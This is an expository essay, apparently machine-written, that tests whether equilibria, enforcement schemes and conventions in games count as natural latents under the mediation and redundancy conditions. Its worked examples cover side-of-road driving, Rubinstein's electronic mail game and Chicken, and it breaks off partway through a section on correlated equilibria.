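# Game-theoretic equilibria and the mediation and redundancy conditions for natural latents

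## What a natural latent requires, and three things in a game that might be one

A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that a modeller adds to explain what people do observe. Psychologists, for example, posit a general mental ability to explain why children who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well at arithmetic. Usually many different latents fit the same data, and two modellers have no reason to pick the same one. A *natural latent* accounts for all the correlation between several observed things, and an observer can work out its value from any one of those things alone. If such a variable exists, it is unique apart from the labels on its values.

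Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Its central concept is the equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. People in an equilibrium often behave in correlated ways. For example, traders in one port accept the same coins, and neighbours greet each other with the same gesture, so someone who has watched a few of them can guess what the next one will do. The feature that explains this correlation might be the range of equilibria the game allows, the threats that hold one equilibrium in place, or the particular equilibrium the group has reached. Whether any of these is a natural latent has a definite answer only once we specify what the observer sees and already knows.

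### Two observers and their hidden variables

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two observers, Alice and Bob, who have learned to predict the same observables, X1 and X2, and agree on the probability of every combination of values. Their models may still explain those observables with quite different latents. W. V. O. Quine raised this worry about theories, which can match on every testable prediction and have no internal structure in common. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice, without knowing which latent Bob picked, can be certain that her latent is a function of his, so that anyone with Bob's concept could compute hers.

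Errors in the conditions are measured in bits, using quantities from information theory. The entropy of a variable, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures how uncertain an observer is about it. A fair coin has one bit of entropy, four equally likely outcomes have two, and an outcome that is already certain has none. H(X | Y) is the entropy that remains, on average, after the observer learns Y. Mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), is how many bits of uncertainty about X are removed by learning Y. It is symmetric, and it is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. I(X; Y | Z) is the same quantity for an observer who already knows Z.

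*Mediation* is the condition that the observables are independent of one another for anyone who knows the latent L:

P(X1, …, Xn | L) = P(X1 | L) × … × P(Xn | L)

With two observables, the mediation error is I(X1; X2 | L), the correlation that remains between them once L is known. With more than two, Wentworth and Lorell use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure, in bits, how far the true distribution is from the factorised one. For two observables, this divergence equals I(X1; X2 | L).

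*Redundancy* is the condition that each observable determines the latent by itself:

H(L | Xi) = 0 for every i

The redundancy error is H(L | Xi), the number of bits of the latent that the single observable Xi leaves undetermined. A latent is natural if it satisfies both conditions, exactly or to within a stated error.

Temperature is a natural latent over the macroscopic lumps of a gas that has settled in a closed container. Every lump has the same temperature, and a careful measurement of any one lump reveals it, so redundancy holds to a very good approximation. Mediation holds because, given the temperature, the jostling of molecules in one lump carries practically no information about the jostling in a lump some distance away.

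Either condition is easy to satisfy alone, but it is hard to satisfy both with one variable. The complete molecular state of one lump mediates perfectly, since it leaves nothing about that lump to learn, but it can't be determined from any other lump. A yes-or-no variable for "warmer than 50 °C" is redundant, but it leaves most of the correlation between lumps unexplained.

Some observables carry too little information to reveal a latent individually. A single roll of a loaded die is weak evidence about its bias, while any 999 rolls out of 1,000 give nearly the same estimate as all of them. A weaker version of redundancy covers such cases by requiring only that an observer can recover the latent from all the observables but one, whichever one is missing. *Calculating natural latents via resampling* describes the usual way to restore the strong version, which is to group the rolls so that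 the first 500 are one observable and the last 500 another. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* groups dogs in the same way. No single dog reveals the general statistics of dogs, but a random set of a thousand does, so the statistics are a natural latent over large sets of dogs and not over individual ones. Similarly, one purchase may reveal nothing about local custom even when a year of purchases by the same person reveals it, so an analyst may find that redundancy fails only because the chosen unit is too small.

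### Why there can be only one

Suppose M mediates between X1 and X2, and each observable alone determines another variable, R. Then M determines R. This is Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* describes M as the only pipe between the two observables, so any information present at both ends must have gone through it.

For two observables the proof is short enough to give, errors included. It rests on two inequalities:

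H(R | M) ≤ I(R; X1 | M) + H(R | X1)

I(R; X1 | M) ≤ I(X1; X2 | M) + H(R | X2)

The upper line splits the uncertainty about R into a part that X1 would remove and a part that it would not. The lower line holds because X2 nearly determines R, so R cannot share much more with X1 than X2 itself does. Putting them together gives

H(R | M) ≤ I(X1; X2 | M) + H(R | X1) + H(R | X2)

which is the mediation error of M plus the two redundancy errors of R. If all of these are zero, R is a function of M. If they are small, M determines R up to a few stray fractions of a bit.

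In a numerical example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority side in the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from biases within about 0.03 of one half, where the two majorities can easily differ. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority side.

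Suppose a latent L satisfies both conditions. Every mediator determines L because L is redundant, so L is the smallest mediator. L also determines every redundant variable because it mediates, so it is the largest redundant variable. If a second latent satisfies both conditions, each determines the other, so the two can differ only by a relabelling, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. In the approximate case, they match up to an error that the bound above controls.

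The result about Alice and Bob follows because Bob's latent is a mediator, and so determines Alice's if hers is natural. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that a mediating latent with guaranteed translation must be natural. X1 trivially mediates between X1 and X2, since knowing X1 leaves nothing about X1 uncertain, so Bob could use X1 as his latent. He could also use X2, for the same reason. Translation is guaranteed in both cases only if X1 and X2 each determine Alice's latent, which is the redundancy condition.

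The guarantee has limits that matter in social settings. Alice and Bob must divide the world into the same observables, and uniqueness holds only relative to those observables. They must also make the same predictions. According to a reply under the online version of *Natural Latents*, the theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy but has no matching tolerance for predictions that agree only roughly. The theorem also establishes only that a translation exists, so Alice and Bob still have to find out which word goes with which variable.

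### When an exact natural latent exists

Most pairs of correlated variables have no exact natural latent. If L is an exact natural latent of X1 and X2, redundancy means that L = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2. Wentworth and Lorell call the equality f1(X1) = f2(X2) a deterministic constraint. Mediation means that X1 and X2 are independent given the value of this constraint. Conversely, if X1 and X2 are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint, that value is an exact natural latent.

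For observables with finitely many values, one can run the test by hand, using a graph that *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* takes from older work in information theory. The graph has a dot for each value of X1 and each value of X2, and a line joins a value of X1 to a value of X2 whenever the two can occur together. The graph has one or more connected pieces. If two people each see one observable and must always write down the same answer, that answer can't be more specific than the name of the piece they are in, so this name is the only serious candidate. It is the natural latent if X1 and X2 are independent within each piece. Otherwise, no exact natural latent exists.

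For example, take three independent fair coins S, A and B, and let X1 be the pair (S, A) and X2 the pair (S, B). A value of X1 can occur together with a value of X2 only if both have the same S, so the graph has two pieces, one for heads and one for tails. Within each piece, A and B vary independently, so S is an exact natural latent. S has one bit of entropy, and I(X1; X2) is also one bit. The entropy of an exact natural latent always equals the mutual information between the observables.

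*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* places this between two quantities from the 1970s. Gács and Körner measured the largest variable that both sides can compute with certainty. Wyner measured the least information needed to fully explain the correlation. The mutual information is at least the Gács–Körner quantity and at most the Wyner quantity, and an exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal. A single rare exception can join two pieces of the graph and rule out an exact natural latent, so nearly all practical uses rely on the approximate errors.

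A constant can be a natural latent in a degenerate case. It has zero entropy, so every observable determines it and redundancy holds trivially. Its mediation error is I(X1; X2), which is zero if the observables are independent or the observer is already certain of them. The constant then satisfies both conditions, and by uniqueness only constants do. Constants carry no information, so a claim that some feature of a society is a natural latent means little until one knows how many bits of entropy the feature has.

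### Two forms of redundancy, and a proof that took two attempts

The condition H(L | Xi) = 0 is the *deterministic* form of redundancy. Earlier work on natural latents used a looser, *stochastic* form, which requires only that each observable add nothing about L for someone who has seen the other: I(L; X2 | X1) = 0 and I(L; X1 | X2) = 0. An identity connects the two:

H(L | X1) = I(L; X2 | X1) + H(L | X1, X2)

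The last term is the uncertainty about L that remains once all the observables are known. It counts as error only in the deterministic form. So an exact natural latent with the result of an unrelated coin toss attached is still an exact stochastic natural latent, even though the toss can't be recovered from the observables.

A reader of *$500 bounty problem* offers a less artificial case. Someone draws a coin with its bias printed on a label and tosses it 200 times, then another 200. The reader expects the full label to be an approximate stochastic natural latent over the two counts of heads, and its first binary digit, which roughly separates coins that favour heads from coins that favour tails, to be a deterministic one. That is about right, but if the label gives the bias to many decimal places, the approximation has an error of half a bit (½ log₂ 2) however long the runs are, because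 the second run halves the variance of the estimate. Fine detail in a latent adds error whether the latent is stochastic or deterministic.

In an earlier version of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth used the stochastic form and obtained a weaker guarantee for Alice and Bob. Bob's latent would contain everything that Alice's latent reveals about the observables, but he could not necessarily compute hers. This is why there is interest in whether every good stochastic natural latent has a good deterministic counterpart. Wentworth and Lorell's *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* offered a proof in August 2025. A commenter there explained the intended intuition with air temperature, which affects both whether a mirror fogs and whether a person has goose pimples. Neither sign reveals the exact temperature, but an observer can tell from either one whether it is "cold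 enough for both", which is a coarser variable. Another commenter pointed out that this works only if the mirror and the skin react at about the same temperature.

In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Gillen and Harwood (2026) describe spending about 20 hours working through the proof, hoping to improve its bound, and instead finding a fatal flaw. One step replaces the latent with a resampled copy, which was supposed to increase the error only slightly. Their counterexamples, strengthened with Lorell's help, showed that the increase can be arbitrarily large. They still believed the claim the proof was meant to establish. In long computer searches over small distributions, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. The flaw does not affect the theorems about uniqueness and translation,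 which assume the deterministic form.

A new proof appeared on 11 August 2026, written with the help of language models and in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It shows that for any two observables with finitely many values, there is a function of the observables whose total error in the deterministic form (the mediation error plus both redundancy errors) is at most 1,771 times the total stochastic error of any latent. Others have since reduced the constant to 96 and proved versions for more than two observables, in which the constant grows with the number of observables. The best possible constant is at least about 1.95, so a value near 2 remains plausible.

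The theorem shows that where stochastic errors approach zero, deterministic errors can too. It is much less useful for a particular game with only a bit or two of correlation. A stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees a deterministic one with a total error below 0.96 bits, but a constant already meets that bound if the players' actions share less than 0.96 bits of information. In small cases, one has to compute the deterministic errors directly.

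### What explanation costs

The errors are not free to vary separately. For any latent over any two observables,

I(L; X1 | X2) + I(L; X2 | X1) = I(L; X1, X2) − I(X1; X2) + I(X1; X2 | L)

The derivation uses only the chain rule, by which the information that a pair carries is the information in one member plus what the other member adds. Applied to L and the pair (X1, X2), it gives

I(L; X1 | X2) = I(L; X1, X2) − I(L; X2)

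Now expand the information that X1 and L together carry about X2. Taking X1 before L gives I(X1; X2) + I(L; X2 | X1). Taking L before X1 gives I(L; X2) + I(X1; X2 | L). These are equal, so

I(L; X2 | X1) = I(L; X2) + I(X1; X2 | L) − I(X1; X2)

Adding this to the previous equation cancels I(L; X2) and leaves the sum rule, whose left side is the total redundancy error in the stochastic form. This total equals the information in the latent beyond what the observables share, plus the shared information that the latent does not explain. In the deterministic form, the total is larger by 2H(L | X1, X2).

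A small example shows how the forms come apart. Someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and two people each catch a glimpse of it. Each misreads it with probability 0.053, independently, so their reports X1 and X2 disagree one time in ten. The reports share 0.531 bits. Calculating from the definitions, in bits:

| Latent | Mediation error | Deterministic redundancy errors, from X1 and from X2 | Stochastic redundancy errors, from X1 and from X2 |
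|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.531 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| A copy of X1 | 0 | 0 and 0.469 | 0 and 0.469 |
| The hidden coin | 0 | 0.298 and 0.298 | 0.171 and 0.171 |

The hidden coin explains all of the correlation between the two reports. Together, the reports carry 0.873 bits about the coin, which *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* gives as Wyner's minimum for this distribution. The sum rule then fixes the total stochastic redundancy error at 0.873 − 0.531 = 0.342, or 0.171 for each report. Someone who has both reports is still 0.127 bits short of certainty about the coin, and the deterministic form adds this to each report's error, giving 0.171 + 0.127 = 0.298. So the coin, which caused the correlation, has the lowest total error in the stochastic form but the highest in the deterministic form, where its total is 0.596, compared with 0.469 for a copy of one report.

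### Equilibria, and three candidates

A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. In an equilibrium, sometimes called a Nash equilibrium, no player could get a higher payoff by switching strategy while the others kept theirs. Many games have several equilibria.

In a repeated game, the same players face the same situation in every round, and each can base today's action on what happened earlier. Later rounds usually count for less. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the present one, so a stream of payoffs u0, u1, u2, … is worth u0 + δu1 + δ²u2 + … today. Losing one unit in every future round therefore reduces that value by δ/(1 − δ), which is 9 units when δ is 0.9 and only 1 unit when δ is 0.5. Patient players thus lose more from a lasting punishment.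 The other players can't hold a player below the minmax payoff, which is the lowest payoff they can force on someone who responds as well as possible.

A strategy in a repeated game is a complete plan, including for situations that may never arise. What happens when everyone follows the equilibrium is *on the path*, and what would happen if someone departed from it is *off the path*. Much of what keeps players from departing is off the path, so nobody observes it when it works well.

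Two fishers share a lake. Each could earn more this week by taking extra fish, but both end up poorer if both do it every week. Three things about their situation might explain why their catches are correlated.

- The **equilibrium set** is every arrangement that would hold if the fishers were in it. They might fish in alternate weeks, or both use small nets, or both take all they can. It depends on the payoffs and on how patient the fishers are. With enough patience the set is usually very large, a result that game theorists call the folk theorem.
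- The **enforcement scheme** is the part of the fishers' strategies that specifies how they punish departures, for instance by taking extra fish for four weeks after a violation.
- The **convention** is the arrangement that these two fishers actually follow, say alternate weeks.

The philosopher David Lewis gave "convention" its best-known definition. As Mellema et al. (2020) restate it in *Social rules for agent systems*, a pattern of behaviour is a convention in a population if everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform on condition that the others do, and if all this is common knowledge. They note that this is close to a Nash equilibrium among people who know the payoffs. Game theorists generally drop the common knowledge requirement, and their looser sense is the useful one here. In that sense, a convention is whichever equilibrium a group plays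 when the game allows several, whether or not anybody could describe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the value of money and the meanings of words among the things philosophers have tried to explain by convention, and few people who use money or words could state the equilibrium they are in.

No published work appears to test any of these three candidates against mediation and redundancy. The closest is *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, from July 2024, in which a customer points at a drink and a bartender has to work out which category of drink the customer means. Both solve the problem by looking for a natural latent over the drinks, using program length in place of probability. This is a coordination game, but the piece doesn't check whether the way they coordinate is itself a natural latent over the players.

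*What's A "Market"?* comes close to connecting equilibria with natural latents. When a market is in equilibrium, all its members trade one good for another at the same rate, which Wentworth compares to the shared temperature of bodies in contact. This suggests a test for redundancy, since each trader's own rate would reveal the price, but the essay does not carry one out. *Agents synchronization* distinguishes natural abstractions, which agents share because they live in the same environment, from socially constructed and somewhat arbitrary things that agents come to share by interacting. The distinction is sensible as an account of where concepts come from, but the mediation and redundancy conditions do not depend on it. They refer only to the joint distribution of the observables, so a custom that two people settled on by accident can satisfy them as well as a temperature can.

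### What the verdict depends on

Whether "the convention" or "the enforcement scheme" is a natural latent depends on the choice of observables. If X1 and X2 are the two fishers' catches over a whole season, each record shows the pattern of alternate weeks. If they are the catches on one day, a catch of zero might mean an off week or bad luck. If they are complete strategies, which an observer could get by reading the code of two fishing robots, the observer can also read the threats, because a strategy includes instructions for play off the equilibrium path.

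The observer's uncertainty matters just as much. Someone who already knows the payoffs and discount factors can work out the equilibrium set without observing any fishing. For that observer, the set is a constant with zero entropy, so it cannot explain any correlation. For an anthropologist who compares a hundred lakes without knowing how rich each one is, the equilibrium set varies from lake to lake and has positive entropy. The convention is likewise a constant for a local who already knows it, but uncertain for a newcomer. The probabilities in all the formulas above are the observer's, so two observers of the same lake can correctly disagree about whether a variable is a natural latent.

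Whether an observer can learn the punishment scheme L from the catches is a separate question from how uncertain the observer was beforehand. Suppose neither fisher ever takes extra fish, and an observer thinks it equally likely that a violation would bring four weeks of punishment or a permanent end to restraint. The catches are the same in both cases, so H(L | X1) is one full bit, and the scheme fails deterministic redundancy as badly as a one-bit latent can. It still passes the stochastic version, with I(L; X2 | X1) equal to zero, because neither fisher's catch carries any information about the scheme. By the sum rule, with both terms on the left at zero and I(L; X1, X2) also at zero, the mediation error must equal the whole of I(X1; X2). The unseen threat may be the reason the fishers behave as they do, but for this observer it explains none of the correlation between their catches. The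 deterministic form is therefore the right one for judging threats, and a single observed violation, followed by a punishment in which both fishers take part, can change the result.

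## Driving on one side of the road

Two cars approach each other on a narrow road. If both drivers keep to their own left, or both to their own right, they pass safely and each gets a payoff of 1. If one keeps left and the other right, they collide and each gets 0. Choosing a side of the road is one of eleven coordination problems that David Lewis used as examples in *Convention* (1969). Drivers hardly care which side they use, provided everyone else uses the same one.

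The game has three equilibria: everyone keeps left, everyone keeps right, or everyone tosses a fair coin at each meeting. Coin-tossing is an equilibrium because a driver who meets a coin-tosser passes safely half the time whichever side they choose, so they can't gain by changing strategy.

Suppose an observer knows that a country has settled on one side of the road, and thinks left and right equally likely. Let L be the convention, and let X1 and X2 be the sides that two of its drivers use. If nobody makes mistakes, X1 = X2 = L. Either driver's side reveals the convention, so H(L | X1) = H(L | X2) = 0. The convention also determines both drivers' sides, so I(X1; X2 | L) = 0. The convention is therefore an exact natural latent of 1 bit, and any other exact natural latent over the two drivers is a relabelling of it.

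The equilibrium set does much worse. The payoffs are the same in left-driving and right-driving countries, so the set contains the same three equilibria in both. It therefore carries 0 bits of information and leaves the whole bit of correlation between the drivers unexplained.

This contrast arises because the convention is arbitrary, as Lewis emphasised. If the payoffs made only one side an equilibrium, the observer would know the side in advance and the convention would carry 0 bits as well. An observer who thought left half as likely as right would start with 0.918 bits of uncertainty about the side.

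Real drivers also differ in their cars and speeds, but the mediation condition still holds as long as those differences are independent across drivers once the side is known.

### Drivers who make mistakes

Now suppose that each driver independently takes the wrong side 1% of the time. Mediation still holds exactly, because once the convention is known, one driver's mistake carries no information about another's. Redundancy no longer holds exactly:

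H(L | X1) = −0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 = 0.066 + 0.014 ≈ 0.081 bits

Grouping the drivers shrinks this error very quickly. If each observable is ten drivers instead of one, a watcher who goes by the majority is completely unsure, with one full bit undetermined, only when exactly five of the ten are on the wrong side. This has probability 252 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁵, or about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. Adding the other possible counts, each weighted by the uncertainty it leaves, brings the redundancy error to 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ bits.

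Grouping also changes which latent has the lower error. With one driver per observable, a copy of the first driver's side has a total error of 0.140 bits in the deterministic form, slightly less than the convention's 0.162. With ten drivers per observable, a copy of the first group includes ten drivers' private mistakes, which raises its error to about 0.81 bits, while the convention's error falls almost to zero.

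These results depend on drivers making mistakes independently. If a road crew instead diverts all traffic to the wrong side on 1% of days, ten drivers seen on the same day reveal no more about the national rule than one does, and the redundancy error stays at 0.081 bits. The mediation error rises to 0.081 bits, because anyone who knows the national rule and sees one diverted car can infer that the next is also diverted. For cars seen on the same day, the exact natural latent is the side in force on that road that day, and the national convention only approximates it.

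### Why certainty is so fragile

Mistakes that produce an error of only 10⁻⁸ bits still reduce the Gács–Körner quantity from 1 bit to 0. That quantity is the entropy of the common part, which identifies the connected piece a pair belongs to in the graph of possible pairs. When drivers never err, the graph has two pieces, left–left and right–right, and the common part is the convention. If mistakes have any positive probability, left–right and right–left are also possible, which joins the two pieces and makes the common part a constant.

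Wyner's quantity, the least information an exact mediator can carry about the observables, barely changes. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) gives it as 1 + h(a) − 2h(b) for two symmetric binary observables, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. On the road, a is the probability that the two drivers disagree and b is the probability that one driver errs. With b = 0.01, a is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198, and the formula gives 0.979 bits. The convention itself is an exact mediator that attains this minimum.

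Calculating the quantities for several error rates, in bits:

| Each driver errs | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner | Redundancy error of the convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1% of the time | 0 | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.011 |
| 1% of the time | 0 | 0.860 | 0.979 | 0.081 |
| 10% of the time | 0 | 0.320 | 0.742 | 0.469 |

The Gács–Körner column drops straight from 1 to 0, while the others change gradually. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) states that, in general, Gács–Körner common information is discontinuous in the underlying probabilities and Wyner's is uniformly continuous. The Gács–Körner quantity stays at 0 for larger groups, because with ten fallible drivers on each side every combination of lefts and rights is still possible. Karakasis and Saad describe a relaxed version, by Salamatian and colleagues,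 in which one person's answer need only be nearly determined by the other's observable. With 1% mistakes, a tolerance of 0.141 bits is enough to restore the whole bit.

The two quantities can also move in opposite directions as more observables are added. A variable that everyone can compute cannot get larger when more people have to compute it, while a full explanation cannot get smaller when it has more to explain. Karakasis and Saad illustrate this with three observables in which each pair shares something that the third lacks. The same structure arises if each pair among three neighbours tosses a coin to decide which of the two gives way at their shared gate. Any two neighbours have an exact natural latent of one bit. The three together have no common part, and a mediator among them needs all three bits, so the neighbourhood has no shared convention even though every pair has one. On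 the road, the convention mediates between all the drivers and never needs more than one bit, however many drivers an observer adds.

### Common knowledge and common belief

Lewis required that a convention be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* entry, he gave the first full philosophical analysis of the idea, and the game theorist Robert Aumann independently gave an alternative definition in 1976.

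Aumann defines common knowledge using possible worlds. With two watchers who each see one driver, we start from the actual world and add every world that the first watcher can't rule out. We then add every world that the second watcher couldn't rule out in any of those, and keep alternating until neither watcher adds a new one. A fact is common knowledge if it is true in every world reached this way.

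This is equivalent to the Gács–Körner construction. In the graph of possible pairs, each line is a possible world. The first watcher can't distinguish lines that meet at the same value of X1, and the second can't distinguish lines that meet at the same value of X2. The worlds reachable by moving between indistinguishable lines are therefore exactly those in the same connected piece of the graph. The most specific common knowledge about the two observables is which piece contains the actual world. Banerjee and Griffith (2015), in *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information*, trace the same structure to Shannon as well, and note that several of these early works introduced it independently.

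Their example shows how knowledge can be mutual without being common. There are four possible worlds. Alice can't tell world 1 from world 4, Bob can't tell world 1 from world 2, and the actual world is 2. Both know that the world is either 1 or 2. But Bob thinks it might be 1, and in world 1 Alice would think it might be 4, so their common knowledge is only that the world isn't 3.

The convention becomes common knowledge between the watchers as soon as each has seen one car, provided that drivers never make mistakes. If drivers err even once in a billion times, it never becomes common knowledge, however many cars the watchers see. Under a strict reading of Aumann's definition, then, almost no custom that people learn by watching one another would qualify as common knowledge. This counts against Lewis only if he meant the same thing by the term.

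A small loss of certainty can have large effects on behaviour. In Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game (1989), two players each choose a safe action or a risky one. Circumstances are more likely to be ordinary than special, and in ordinary circumstances both players do best by playing safe. In special circumstances, each gains M if both take the risk, but a player who takes it alone loses L, which is larger than M, and a player who plays safe gets nothing. Only the first player learns which circumstances hold. If they are special, the first player's computer automatically sends a message to the second player's computer, and each computer then confirms every message it receives until one goes missing. Each message goes missing with a small probability ε, and each player sees only how many messages their own computer has sent.

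A second player who has received no message thinks circumstances are probably ordinary and plays safe. If the first player's computer has sent one message and received no reply, either the message went missing, with probability ε, or it arrived and the reply went missing, with probability (1 − ε)ε. The chance that the message went missing, in which case the second player plays safe, is therefore 1/(2 − ε), just over one half. Since L is larger than M, the risk isn't worth taking. The same reasoning applies to the second player after one message, to the first after two, and so on. If the first player plays safe in ordinary circumstances, both players always play safe in equilibrium, however many confirmations they receive. If ε were zero, they could both take the risk and collect M.

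The missing information is tiny when measured in bits. If special circumstances have probability 0.4 and ε is 0.01, the first player knows for certain whether the circumstances are special, and the second player's remaining uncertainty averages only 0.035 bits.

The result depends partly on the endless automatic replies, which remove an equilibrium that exists without them. If the first player sends a single message and the second never answers, there is an equilibrium in which the first takes the risk whenever circumstances are special and the second takes it whenever the message arrives. This equilibrium holds as long as (1 − ε)M is larger than εL, which at ε = 0.01 means L below 99M.

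Dov Monderer and Dov Samet (1989) replaced common knowledge with a graded version. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has happened. A fact is common p-belief if a p-evident event has occurred that makes everyone believe the fact with probability at least p. At p = 1, this is essentially common knowledge.

With a 1% mistake rate, suppose each watcher sees a driver on the left. Each then believes with probability 0.99 that the convention is left, and with probability 0.98 that the other also saw a driver on the left, so the convention is common 0.98-belief. That would support a joint action even if the loss from acting alone were up to 49 times the gain from acting together. If each watcher sees ten drivers and at least six keep left, the convention is common p-belief with p about 0.9999, and the ratio rises to nearly 10,000.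 In the electronic mail game, by contrast, special circumstances are never common p-belief for any p of one half or more, because at whatever number of messages the players set as the minimum, one of them thinks it slightly more likely than not that the total falls short.

The two cases differ in mediation. Someone who sees a car on the left learns about the other watcher's car only through the convention, and is almost as confident about what the other believes as about the convention. In the electronic mail game, the two message counts are closely tied even when the circumstances are known, with a mediation error of about 2.4 bits at the values above. Each player's count therefore gives them a new reason for doubt about the other's. A small redundancy error usually produces common belief when mediation also holds, but it isn't enough by itself.

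### Two observers with different suspicions

The guarantee that Alice can translate Bob's latent into hers assumes that they make the same predictions. Nearly identical predictions are not always enough, and the standard counterexample is known as tiny mixtures. Alice assigns 99.9% probability to a country having settled on one side of the road and 0.1% to its drivers tossing coins. Bob assigns 99.9% to coin tosses and 0.1% to a settled side. Both think left and right are equally likely if there is a settled side. In this example, drivers make no mistakes, and each observable is a group of twenty drivers.

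Alice and Bob agree on the equilibrium set but disagree about which equilibrium is in play. For Alice, the equilibrium in play has 1.010 bits of entropy, nearly all of it about which side people drive on. For Bob, it has only 0.012 bits, so he can replace it with a constant and leave only 0.012 bits of correlation unexplained. Each has a latent natural to within about a hundredth of a bit, but nobody can compute Alice's latent from Bob's.

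Alice's and Bob's predictions differ by just under 10 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence, however many drivers they consider. Over a thousand drivers, that averages about a hundredth of a bit per driver. Whether 10 bits in total is small is debatable, since Alice and Bob would bet very differently on the first few cars.

A variant avoids that objection. Suppose each observable is one driver's choices on 100,000 different roads. Bob is certain that drivers toss a coin on every road. Alice mostly agrees but gives a 0.1% probability that each road has its own rule, which both drivers obey. Their probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.001. A constant is an exact natural latent for Bob, but for Alice it leaves about 0.001 × 100,000 = 100 bits unexplained, because the two drivers' choices share one bit per road if the rules exist.

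*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* calls tiny mixtures the main remaining loophole in the argument for translation, but says the observers could in principle resolve their disagreement by experiment, since their predictions differ. This is easy in the version with twenty drivers. If all twenty keep left, Bob's odds in favour of a settled side rise from 1 to 999 to about 525 to 1.

Even before they run the experiment, Alice and Bob can use the same latent while assigning different probabilities to its values. "Left, right or neither" works for both of them, because a group of twenty drivers nearly always reveals which it is. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* proves more generally that if a latent is natural for a mixture of models, and small changes in the weights don't affect its errors, then it is approximately natural for each model in the mixture. The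 guarantee is weak for unlikely models, since the error for a model can be as large as the mixture's error divided by that model's weight, which is 1,000 times the mixture's error for a model with a weight of 0.1%.

Resampling partly solves this problem by giving both observers the same method for building a latent. In *Calculating natural latents via resampling*, an observer redraws each observable from what the others predict, and uses the redrawn values together as the latent. Take three groups of twenty drivers. If the second and third groups all keep left, Alice redraws the first as twenty drivers on the left. Bob does the same, because his odds in favour of a settled side are by then about 550 million to one. If some of those forty drivers keep left and others keep right, both observers redraw the first group by tossing twenty coins. They therefore compute practically the same latent,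 although they began with opposite opinions. For three or more observables, if any latent is natural to within small errors, the resampled one is guaranteed to be natural to within a fixed multiple of those errors. A bad resampled latent therefore means that no good latent exists.

The repair is partial because Bob need not use the recipe, and by his own probabilities a constant is simpler and almost as good. The recipe also needs enough data in each observable. With one driver per group, Bob sees two cars on the left but still thinks it 500 times as likely that drivers toss coins as that they have settled on a side. He therefore redraws the third car's side by coin toss, while Alice puts it on the left.

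## Two drivers at a junction: public signals, private advice and random choice

Two drivers who meet at a junction want to do different things, unlike drivers on a narrow road, who want to do the same thing. Each can go or yield. If one goes and the other yields, the first gets 7 and the second gets 2. If both yield, they lose a little time and get 6 each. If both go, they crash and get 0. Game theorists call this game Chicken. These payoffs come from Aumann's *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987).

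The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver always goes and the other always yields. In the third, both choose at random. If the other driver yields with probability p, yielding earns 6p + 2(1 − p) on average and going earns 7p. The two are equal when p = 2/3, so if both drivers yield two thirds of the time, neither can gain by changing. Each then earns an average of 14/3, or about 4.67.

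As in the road example, the equilibrium set carries 0 bits, but how the drivers choose their actions matters a great deal. Below, X1 and X2 are the two drivers' actions at a single meeting, and the observer knows which method the drivers use to choose them.

### A light that both drivers can see

Suppose a traffic light shows green to one driver and red to the other, and each driver is equally likely to get the green. A driver who sees green expects the other to yield, so going earns 7 and yielding earns 6. A driver who sees red expects the other to go, so yielding earns 2 and going earns 0. Both drivers therefore obey the light, and each earns 4.5 on average.

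Like the side of the road, the state of the light is an exact natural latent of 1 bit, because it determines both drivers' actions and either action reveals it. But the light changes from one meeting to the next, so its state isn't a lasting fact about the drivers.

### Drivers who choose independently

In the random equilibrium, the drivers crash in one meeting out of nine. Their actions are independent, so only a constant is an exact natural latent.

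This can happen without either driver tossing a coin. Aumann, building on work by John Harsanyi, interprets the probabilities as each driver's uncertainty about what the other will do. Each driver may have a definite reason to go or yield, such as being late for work. The result is the same as long as the reasons are private and unrelated, and each driver thinks the other will yield with probability 2/3.

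### Advice given in private

*Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Aumann, 1974) introduced a more general idea, the correlated equilibrium. Chance selects a combination of actions, and each player learns only their own action, which serves as advice. This arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by ignoring the advice while the others follow it.

In Aumann's example, a referee draws one of three cards with equal probability. On one card both drivers yield, on another only the first driver goes, and on the third only the second driver goes. The referee privately tells each driver what to do.

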